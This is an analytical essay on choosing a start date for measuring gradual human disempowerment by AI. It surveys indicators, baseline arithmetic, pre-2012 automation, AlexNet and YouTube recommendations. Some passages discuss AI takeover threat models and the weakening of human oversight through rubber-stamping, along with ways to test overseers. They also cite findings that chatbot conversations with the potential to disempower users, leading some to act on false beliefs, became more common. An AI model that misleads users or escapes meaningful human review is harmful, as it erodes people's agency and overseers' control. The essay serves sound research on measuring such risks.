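# Start dates for measuring human disempowerment by AI: 2012, 2017, 2019 and November 2022

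## What does a start date do when human influence is measured?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this can happen without deliberate misuse or abrupt harmful action by AI systems, the two dangers that most writing on AI risk deals with. In their account, companies, governments and individuals each hand over a little more to AI because it saves them money or time, and the combined effect is a large loss of human influence.

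Human influence is the degree to which people's choices and work determine what a social system does. People exert it openly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also exert it without trying, because economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour and thought to run. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues cite oil states as a case where that reason is weaker, because they depend less on their taxpayers. If AI does the work, people lose the unintended kind of influence first, and may then lose the open kind, since people without economic power have less to bargain with.

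In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy and GDP keeps growing while humans play a shrinking part in economic decisions. In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs. Ordinary measures of prosperity could therefore fail to detect relative disempowerment. Anyone who wants to show that it is under way needs an indicator (a measurable series that stands in for human influence) and a start date from which to count the change.

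### Indicators without a reference year

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Their first economic indicator is labour's share of GDP, which they say has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. They also suggest measuring AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy industries and industries that rely on people. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI, the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AIs, and changes in how culture passes from person to person. They also want tests of how well AI models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create ideologies. Their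 political indicators are the complexity of legislation (a proxy for whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security services, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Some measures of human influence can go back much further than others. Statisticians have published labour's share of income for decades, and a researcher could compute the complexity of statutes for any year whose statutes survive. But the national accounts don't record AI separately, and a count of corporate decisions made mainly by AI in 2012 would be guesswork.

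Kulveit and colleagues give no reference year for their list. They do not say whether to compare today's labour share with that of 2012, that of 1990 or some ideal value, and they admit that many of these systems lack "external reference points". Nobody can point to an economy that people steer completely and use it as the top of a scale. The paper claims only that present systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and even that is open to dispute. The forum essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that existing models assume a society whose collective thinking works well enough. Without an absolute scale, the practical substitute is comparison with the past, which is why the choice of start date matters so much.

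Later work has not supplied a start year. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might eventually detect disempowerment early, but calls for a formal framework to define it first. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for the erosion of human decision-making. They recommend that organisations and governments track it over time, without specifying a first year. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to monitor key indicators across economic, cultural and social systems, but its introduction gives no common starting point. One of Kulveit's co-authors has gathered warning signs in a *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, including Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government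 minister. Such news items are dated, but they don't provide a measured level that could serve as a baseline.

A measured series exists for conversations with one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Conversations with the potential to disempower the user became more common over that year. The researchers chose rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. How far back the series can go therefore depends on data retention, not on when disempowerment may have begun.

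Anyone who wants a start year for disempowerment has to take one from the history of machine learning, labour economics or studies of AI-written text. Four milestones are the obvious candidates. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin and turned much of the field towards deep learning. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of text across large amounts of writing. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of passable prose. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public use a model of this kind for free through a chat window.

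The start date also determines which automation belongs to the baseline, since anything machines already decided before that date is included in it. Kulveit and colleagues mention in passing that algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics already make a small share of economic choices. A recommendation algorithm that a shop installed in 2015 can count towards the loss of human influence if measurement starts in 2012, but is part of the baseline if it starts in 2022.

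### Reference level or moment of treatment

A date can serve as a reference level or as a moment of treatment. The two uses make quite different demands on it.

A start date used as a reference level only sets the point from which change is measured. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, for example, reports how the mix of occupations in the labour market changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. This measurement doesn't assume that ChatGPT caused the change. A start date two years earlier could have given a different but equally correct number.

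An event study asks for more. The researcher picks a date on which something supposedly began to act on people, divides them into a more exposed and a less exposed group, and compares the groups before and after. Labour economists often put the date at November 2022: the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* sorts occupations by AI exposure and follows employment in each group since ChatGPT's introduction, using records from the payroll company ADP. In its simplest form the estimate is

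effect = (loss in the more exposed group) − (loss in the less exposed group).

If the more exposed group loses 12 points after the date and the less exposed group loses 9, the estimated effect is 3 points. The subtraction is meant to remove anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, but it also removes any loss that AI caused equally in both. This matters more for human influence than for jobs. If a government came to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of wages, its incentive to listen to programmers and to roofers might fall by the same amount, and comparing the two groups would not detect the change.

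The start date also has to be right, because if AI was already affecting the more exposed group before then, the two groups will already have been drifting apart. Economists call this drift a pre-trend and usually treat it as a warning that something other than AI is causing it, but it could equally mean that the researcher has dated AI too late. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect early effects: firms and individuals who foresee automation stop investing in human skills before it arrives.

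Sharma and colleagues found that the prevalence of potentially disempowering conversations rose sharply around June 2025, close to the release of two new Claude models. They conclude that the release alone cannot fully explain the rise, because it unfolded over several months rather than in a single step. They also suspect that the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. Late 2024 is still usable as a reference level for their series.

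### What the date adds and removes

Write I(t) for the value of an indicator in year t, scaled so that a higher value means more human influence. (For something like the complexity of legislation, where a rise is the bad direction, the sign has to be turned round.) The loss between a start date b and an end year t is

L(b,t) = I(b) − I(t).

Take two start dates, b1 and b2, and subtract one loss from the other:

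L(b1,t) − L(b2,t) = [I(b1) − I(t)] − [I(b2) − I(t)] = I(b1) − I(b2).

If two researchers measure the loss in the same indicator from different start dates, their results will differ by the amount the indicator changed between those dates. This difference is the same number of points whether they stop in 2026 or in 2040, so later observations can't settle which of them is right. It does matter less in proportion as the total loss grows. If an indicator barely moved between two start dates, the choice between them hardly matters. For example, people wrote nearly all books and articles in both 2012 and 2017, so the two dates give practically the same answer for the human share of written content.

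When an indicator does move, the start date affects how much change is measured. Suppose an indicator stands at 100 in 2012, falls by 1 point a year until 2022, and then by 3 points a year until 2026, when it reaches 78.

| Start date | Value at the start | Loss by 2026, in points | Loss as a share of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 100 | 22 | 22.0% |
| 2017 | 95 | 17 | 17.9% |
| 2019 | 93 | 15 | 16.1% |
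| 2022 | 90 | 12 | 13.3% |

With the same data, measuring from 2012 gives almost twice the loss that measuring from November 2022 does. The difference is the 10 points the indicator had already lost by 2022, which the later start date leaves out.

A baseline can also include a trend. Someone may argue that the indicator was already falling by a point a year and that only the acceleration needs explaining. Extending the 2012–2022 line to 2026 gives 86. The actual value is 78, so the measured loss is now 8 points. Of the original 22 points, the later starting level excludes 10 and the trend excludes another 4. The amount excluded by the trend grows by a point every year, while the amount excluded by the starting level stays at 10. If both rates of decline continued until 2032, the trend would exclude 10 points too.

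If the trend is treated as normal, starting in 2017 or 2019 also gives 8 points, because the indicator was on the same straight line at both dates. The choice of start date then matters less than the decision to treat the slope as normal, which a researcher can easily make without noticing. Whether that decision is sound depends on what caused the early decline. If the cause was trade or an ageing population, counting from 2012 wrongly attributes 14 points to AI. If it was predictive machine learning (systems that classify, rank or forecast from data), starting in 2022 and extending the trend treats most of the loss as normal. A researcher cannot tell from the series alone which explanation is right.

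### Exposure and influence

So far I(t) has stood for human influence by assumption. The series that are easiest to find mostly track AI exposure, which is how much AI could affect an occupation, firm or activity, or how much people there already use it. A rise in exposure often does not mean a fall in influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone uses AI to write all of their code, that does not necessarily disempower them in any important sense, and many people will see it as a good thing. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence among their open research questions. Losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering either. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver is not disempowered, as Sharma and colleagues use the word,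 because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values.

Human influence can also fall where measured exposure is low. Moon and Boudreaux describe a mechanism they call agenda control, in which people still make the decisions but AI systems shape which alternatives they see. For example, a hiring panel might interview five candidates after software has rejected the other 495. A survey of the panel members' own AI use would record nothing if they never used AI tools themselves.

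The forum post suggests a more direct measure of human influence, which is whether people can predict the important features of what a system will do. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has influence over the picture, while someone who prompts an image generator and keeps the best result is closer to a curator. Prediction matters because formal measures of power can mislead on their own. A person with a remote control for the universe could in principle bring about anything, but gains little power from it without knowing what the buttons do.

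Another of the post's tests is to ask people, in surveys or in interviews alongside the adoption figures. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential, and that most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Self-reports would probably miss such people.

The most practical test is for rubber-stamping, where a human formally approves what an AI proposes without really checking it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that AI agents at the leading developers produce so much work so quickly that reviewers must either rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more agents. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) recommends tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have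 to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations are bad. Staff who reject 2% of recommendations may be catching every bad one if 2% are bad, but at most a tenth of them if 20% are bad. The forum post proposes planting errors in the cases sent to overseers and checking whether they flag them. One commenter on the post thought planted errors would catch many failures, but mainly the expected kinds. They would not reveal when an organisation spots a problem but acts too slowly, or does nothing for fear of liability.

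*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a survey of how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions at AI developers, such as which research to prioritise and which models to deploy. This would measure influence more closely than a count of users does, though taking part in a decision can mean anything from drafting a memo to settling the outcome.

Moon and Boudreaux try to measure who determines a result. They look at decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to determine it, and measure how these are distributed, how small they can be and who is in them. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members are enough, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems replace two of the members, there are still ten coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of people. Their model also has an end state, in which a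 single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Distance from that end state would be a reference point of the kind Kulveit and colleagues found lacking, and it would need no start date. However, using it requires knowing who can decide what in a real institution, and in most institutions that is harder to establish than the voting rules of a committee.

Researchers cannot run the direct tests on past years. They cannot, for example, plant errors in the files of loan officers in 2012, or ask an editor in 2019 to predict what a ranking algorithm would do next. A series built on such tests can begin only in the year someone first runs them. For earlier years, researchers depend on indirect indicators like labour's share of income, which may have moved for reasons unrelated to AI.

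## What had machines already taken over before 2012?

The baseline for all four start dates includes the same half-century of automation. When AlexNet won its competition in 2012, software already handled most trading in American shares, approved mortgages, issued traffic fines and chose which web pages people saw first. This earlier automation ran partly on hand-written rules and partly on statistics. People disagree about how much human influence it had removed by then, and if it had removed a lot, even 2012 is a late start date.

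### Share trading

In 1975, when Congress called for a national market system, people on exchange floors still did most of the trading in American shares. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the US securities regulator, describes how computers took over. NASDAQ-listed shares had traded in a highly automated way for more than a decade. Shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, nearly 80% of the market by value, traded mainly on its floor until October 2006, when the exchange began to offer fully automated access to its quotations. In 2005 the SEC had adopted a rule under which electronic markets no longer had to wait for a person on the floor to honour a better price quoted by hand. Trading in New York-listed shares then changed quickly, according to the SEC's figures.

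| New York-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Shares traded per day | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

By 2010, high-frequency traders accounted for half or more of all share volume, according to typical estimates. These firms trade their own money using very fast programs and try to end each day holding almost nothing. The estimates varied widely, partly because high-frequency trading had no settled definition. On many exchanges, the firms had largely replaced specialists, who were dealers with a privileged place on the floor and a duty in return to keep the market orderly. The new firms generally had no such privileges or duties.

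Slower investors used algorithms too, mostly to split a large order into many small ones. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, describes an investor choosing an algorithm from a drop-down menu, after which the algorithm often runs without human intervention.

On 6 May 2010 one of these algorithms helped set off the "flash crash". A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's trader could have managed the sale personally but chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If traders passing contracts back and forth raised the volume from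 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the algorithm would try to sell 9,000 in the next minute instead of 4,500, even though no new investor had turned up to buy.

The sale took 20 minutes. The same investor had once made a sale of similar size by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. American shares lost around $1 trillion in value but soon recovered most of it (Fortune, 2020). The algorithm wasn't the only cause. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, points out in the statement *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that buyers were already scarce.

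### Credit scores and mortgages

Large American shops and finance companies began to score borrowers in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks, finance companies and credit card issuers did the same, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). To build a score, a statistician collects records of past loans, traditionally including at least 1,500 that went bad, and estimates how each characteristic of the borrower changes the odds of repayment:

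log(p / (1 − p)) = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here p is the probability that the borrower repays, each x is a characteristic such as the number of late payments, and each w is the weight that best fits the past records. A typical model has eight to fifteen characteristics. The lender converts the weights into points, adds them up for each applicant and compares the total with a cut-off. Lenders were thus using predictive machine learning, in the broad sense, decades before AlexNet.

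Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, estimated in 2007 that its scores were involved in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year and more than 75% of new American mortgages. "Involved" can mean anything from the score deciding the application to a loan officer looking at it alongside other numbers.

Mortgage lenders were slower to hand over the decision. In the early 1990s human underwriters still read most applications and checked them against written limits, such as a maximum ratio of debt payments to income. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen report in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that these limits settled the easy applications. In marginal ones, underwriters relied on intuition, for example about whether a large deposit made up for high debts. Programs that imitated the underwriters were unsuccessful. Models that estimated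 the risk of default from thousands of old loans did much better.

Freddie Mac, one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, condensed its model into a one-page worksheet. An application with more than 15 risk points failed. A borrower whose debt payments exceeded half of their income got 30 points, but a credit score above 790 removed 16, so the loan passed with 14. Another borrower with much lower debts but a credit score of 640 got 17 points and failed.

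The company then compared the worksheet with its own reviewers on about 1,000 loans it had already bought. Scoring 700 of them with the worksheet took a few hours, while the reviewers needed six months for all of them. Each method approved about half of the loans, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed. Loans the reviewers had rejected did about as well as the ones they had approved.

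In 1995 Freddie Mac released its automated underwriting software, Loan Prospector, and its rival Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) traces their adoption by lenders. Less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997, but around 60% did by 2001. These figures overstate how many decisions the software made by itself. For most ordinary applications, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution", and a human underwriter had to review the cautions. Cautions probably became less common as Freddie Mac loosened the rules. In tests on the same batch of old loans, the 1995 version accepted 45% and the 2000 version accepted 87%.

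The software changed how much some people could borrow. Loan Prospector sometimes approved borrowers whose debt payments came to 72% of their income, when manual guidelines usually set the limit at 36%. To separate the effect of the new rules from that of faster processing, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with the first to use Desktop Underwriter, which initially just automated Fannie Mae's existing manual rules. The share of loans worth more than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points more among Loan Prospector's users than among Desktop Underwriter's, from an average of 22%. Loan Prospector saved its users only about four days per loan compared with similar lenders that had adopted neither system. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also find that the looser rules pushed up house prices. Foote and colleagues attribute the housing boom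 of the 2000s to buyers' optimism instead, but they agree that the models had relaxed lending standards in the 1990s.

### Fines and student grants

The Dutch state let computers make legal decisions about individual citizens. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows two cases over several decades.

Dutch officials once had great freedom in awarding student grants. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To automate each step, the agency had to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and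 the official pressed a button to accept it. Under a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person considered the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990 a speeding driver first dealt with a police officer, who might let them off with a warning. A driver who refused to pay could put their case to a public prosecutor, and then to a judge. From 1990 cameras photographed number plates, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computers turned the files into fines and posted them without human intervention. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, but few did. At first the notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

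Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, an organisation whose staff design and maintain systems but no longer handle individual cases. They say that the computer dealt with the overwhelming majority of traffic cases by itself, but do not give the number of fines or grants. They limit the claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if/then structure. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

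### Search and recommendation

Web search automated a smaller decision, which is what to show someone first. Human editors compiled the early web directories, such as Yahoo's. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described a system that covered at least 24 million pages and ranked them partly by the links between them. The score of a page A was

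PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides its own score among the pages it links to, so a link from an important page with few other links is worth the most.

Collaborative filtering, which predates recommenders built on deep learning, uses people's tastes in a similar way. In 1994 Paul Resnick and colleagues presented GroupLens, which predicted how much a reader would like a message on an internet discussion board by using the ratings of others who had agreed with that reader before. In 2003 Amazon's engineers Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York explained how their shop, which by then had more than 29 million customers, recommended products that customers tended to buy together.

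Both methods used choices people had already made, such as which pages to link to or which books to buy. No editor decided what a particular visitor would see, but millions of people had unknowingly contributed to it. The number of customers or indexed pages measures how far these systems reached, but a baseline for their influence over choices would need to measure how often people simply took the first suggestion.

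### Routine jobs and routine text

Computers also took over work that involved little judgement. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in tasks with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and help people in tasks that require problem-solving or complex communication. Using American data from 1960 to 1998, they found that routine work shrank most where computers spread fastest.

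In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how industrial robots affected jobs and wages in American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They treated a place as more exposed if robots were advancing quickly in its industries. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The most exposed places had followed similar trends to other places before 1990, so the earlier trends don't suggest another cause. Studies that start in 2012 or later don't count these losses, because they are already in the baseline.

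Programs had also taken over some routine writing. In October 2002 a program called Rambot added some 30,000 articles about American towns and counties to the English Wikipedia by putting census figures into ready-made sentences. These were a large share of an important reference work, which had only about 100,000 articles by the following January. But few people read the entry on any one small town, so the articles would have had little effect on Kulveit and colleagues' indicator, which covers widely consumed content.

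### Did people lose influence?

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people's decisions and actions still guide most economic activity. They think algorithms make only a small share of economic choices, though they don't give a figure. Presumably they think the share was no larger in 2012.

Kulveit and colleagues compare automated choices with everything that happens in the economy, while high-frequency firms' share of trading and the computer's share of Dutch fines each describe a single activity, so their claim and these figures can both be right. It is also unclear what counts as a choice. If a pension fund decides to sell a million shares and software splits the order into trades of the average 2009 size, the result is one human decision and more than 3,700 automated trades. A count of trades would make people look almost irrelevant, although they still decided what the fund should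 own. It is more useful to ask who wrote the rules, who could override them and whether the system still needed human work.

People wrote the rules for Dutch fines and grants. Parliament passed the laws, and software designers decided what vague terms in them should mean. Bovens and Zouridis see these designers as the successors to the old officials, because their choices affected what citizens received. For example, an administrative court rejected the way the designers had coded the rules on students' travel expenses. Hundreds of case managers lost their discretion, and a much smaller group of designers gained it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about power passing to AI, which they distinguish from this kind of concentration of power among a few people.

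Credit models are a harder case. A model of past defaults, not a person, determined that a credit score above 790 should take 16 points off a borrower's risk. People still had a good deal of control over the models. They chose what to predict, American law barred the use of race, sex and religion, and lenders using ordinary credit scores set their own cut-offs. But Freddie Mac kept Loan Prospector's rules secret from the lenders that used it. Loan officers and applicants lost influence over the outcome, and Freddie Mac's staff gained some. Human judgement also became less varied. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that house prices in different counties moved more closely together when their lenders shared an underwriting system.

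People with the right to overrule a machine often had little control in practice. Dutch grant officials could formally reject the computer's proposals in the early 1980s, but they simply approved them, so rubber-stamping predates all four start dates. Drivers could still appeal fines after 1990, but on narrower grounds. A prosecutor had once been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, and the new law no longer allowed this. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, which would let citizens raise circumstances that the software had no field for. In the flash crash, people had the authority to intervene but very little time. The futures exchange's software halted the slide by pausing trading for five seconds, and staff at the stock exchanges cancelled the most distorted trades afterwards.

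The best evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' view is that all these systems still depended on human work. Police staff entered the camera data, underwriters dealt with the cautions, and people made the links that search engines relied on. More importantly, the Dutch state still relied on taxes from people's wages after it automated its fines, so it had as much reason as before to keep its citizens productive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results suggest this was too optimistic for some places, since employment fell where robots spread. Workers there probably lost bargaining power too, but the economy as a whole still needed labour.

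Earlier automation had done little to reduce the influence people get from being needed by economies and states, but it had done much more to reduce individuals' influence over decisions about themselves. A Dutch driver stopped for speeding in 1985 could explain why to a police officer, but one caught by a camera in 1995 could not. Labour's share of income would not register that loss. An indicator of human involvement in traffic fines would, but only if measurement started before 1990. By 2012 that indicator is already close to zero and can barely fall, however much AI the agency adds later.

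## What does a 2012 start count as AI?

Someone who measures human disempowerment from 2012 counts predictive machine learning as AI. Statisticians who built earlier models, such as credit scores, chose in advance which characteristics the model would use, such as the number of late payments. Nobody could do this for photographs, because a dog may face any direction or sit half behind a sofa, and no short list of measurements separates it from a cat in every picture. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, learned the useful characteristics by itself from labelled examples, and researchers soon applied the method to translation and recommendations.

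### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto for the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants wrote programs to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories that included more than a hundred breeds of dog. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. No other team that year beat the 2011 winner's error rate of 25.8%.

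A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers in them, called weights. AlexNet had about 60 million weights in eight layers. It took in the colour values of an image's pixels and gave out a probability for each category. During training, the program processed a batch of labelled photographs, measured the error E in its answers, and changed every weight w a little in the direction that reduced the error:

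new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as the weight grows, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The team went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. To stop the network from memorising the photographs, they also trained it on cropped and mirrored copies, and switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each step. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of them trained on extra photographs, but a single network had an error rate of about 18% and would still have won easily.

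Few of these ideas were new. Banks had used similar networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, and Google put neural networks into Android's speech recognition in 2012. Researchers date the turn to deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) from AlexNet because it won by a wide margin and other teams quickly adopted similar networks. Most of the leading teams in the 2013 contest used them, and that year Google bought the company the three researchers had founded. Radanliev (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, lists AlexNet and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, among the milestones that made deep learning a dominant approach.

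Studies that start around 2012 often count more than deep learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) identifies AI jobs in American job advertisements by the skills that employers ask for. Its list includes deep learning and image recognition, but also random forests and support vector machines, which statisticians were using well before AlexNet. This makes AI harder to separate from earlier automation. If a lender replaced its scorecard with a neural network in 2015, its use of AI rose, but its loan officers had already lost those decisions to the scorecard. If an insurer began using AI to assess dented cars from photographs instead of sending an inspector, people did lose decisions. A count of AI adopted since 2012 treats the two firms alike.

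### What people watch on YouTube

YouTube's recommendation system is the best-documented early case of deep learning affecting a very large public. YouTube began recommending videos in 2008, at first by ranking them by popularity on a single "Trending" page that few people used. Most viewing then came from searches or from links shared elsewhere. The company later personalised its suggestions, but relied on clicks to judge what people liked, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it added watch time, the minutes people spent on a video, and total views immediately fell by 20%.

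YouTube's neural networks came later. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a two-stage system. The networks had about a billion adjustable parameters, and engineers trained them on hundreds of billions of examples, according to The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016).

A first network cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates. It represents each video as a list of numbers, which it learns from what people watch one after another. It averages the lists for the videos a user has already watched, does the same for the user's searches, adds facts such as location, and turns all this into a list of numbers for the user. The candidates are the videos whose numbers fit the user's best. A second network then puts the candidates in order by estimating

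expected watch time = probability of a click × average time watched after a click

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a lurid title and gets 100 clicks, but people leave after 10 seconds. The other gets 40 clicks, and people stay for five minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the lurid video first. Ranking by watch time puts the other first, because it averages 12 seconds of viewing per showing and the lurid one averages 1. People chose what the system should maximise, so they still had a large say in what it did. The engineers also designed hundreds of input features for the ranking network by hand, because raw data about users' behaviour did not work well.

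At a trade show in January 2018, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said 70% of watch time came from recommendations, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018). Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations drive 70% of what we watch* noted that people watched a billion hours a day, so recommendations accounted for about 700 million of them. The figure is approximate. CBS News' *CES* (2018) reported "more than 75 percent" from the same remarks, and YouTube itself says only that recommendations drive a "significant" amount of viewing, more than subscriptions or search do.

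Deep learning does not account for the whole 70%, because YouTube already recommended videos without it, and there is no published 2012 figure to compare with Mohan's. The 70% figure also measures reach better than influence, since a viewer who clicks on a recommended video from a favourite channel might have searched for it anyway. Still, in 2008 people mostly found videos by looking for them or through other people, and by 2018 software was suggesting most of what they watched. Kulveit and colleagues' indicator of who creates widely consumed content would not have shown this change, since people were still making the videos.

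Some influence over what became popular passed from viewers and video makers to YouTube's staff, much as Freddie Mac's staff had gained influence over mortgages. In 2019 the company began to demote what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories. Human evaluators rated videos, and a model learned to apply their judgements to the entire site. Viewers in the United States then spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to.

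### Measuring which jobs are exposed

YouTube could count its own recommendations, but in the 2010s most employers published nothing about their use of AI. Economists instead estimated which occupations AI could affect. Most used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the abilities and tasks involved in more than 800 occupations.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, started from progress in AI research between 2010 and 2015. They refined the measure in *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and again in 2021. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) describes the 2021 version. It covers ten applications of AI, including image recognition, speech recognition, translation and strategy games, for which the Electronic Frontier Foundation,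 a digital rights group, had tracked progress. Online workers rated how closely each application relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension or a steady hand. Adding up the ratings for one ability j gives its AI score, Aⱼ. The exposure of an occupation is then the weighted average

exposure = Σ (Aⱼ × Wⱼ) / Σ Wⱼ

where Wⱼ is larger the more prevalent and important the ability is in that occupation. Take just two abilities, written comprehension with an AI score of 6 and arm strength with a score of 1. An office job that gives them weights of 12 and 3 has an exposure of 5. A warehouse job with the weights reversed has an exposure of 2.

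Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020) scores occupations by how much their tasks overlap with AI patents. Webb extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from the patents' titles and searched for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A patent for diagnosing a condition, for example, matches a doctor's task of diagnosing a patient's condition. The method needs no opinions about what AI can do, but it depends on inventors and O*NET's writers choosing the same words, and many patented inventions are never used. Webb also scored occupations separately using patents for ordinary software, which helps distinguish AI from earlier automation.

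Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock asked which tasks would suit machine learning, whether or not anyone had built a system to do them. They wrote 23 questions to ask about each task and had online workers answer them for the work described in O*NET. Tasks suit machine learning when, for instance, there are many recorded examples and it is clear what counts as a good result. Their measure is more forward-looking than the other two, which stay close to existing capabilities.

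Acemoglu and colleagues compared the three and found that they pick out quite different jobs.

| Measure | Occupations with high scores | Occupations with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Managers, professionals, office staff | Service, production and construction workers |
| Webb | Better-paid occupations in general | Office and sales staff |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Office and sales staff | Professionals, most manual workers |

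An economist who starts in 2012 must decide whether office staff are exposed to AI, and the answer depends on which exposure score they use. None of the scores shows whether AI would replace the people in an occupation or help them.

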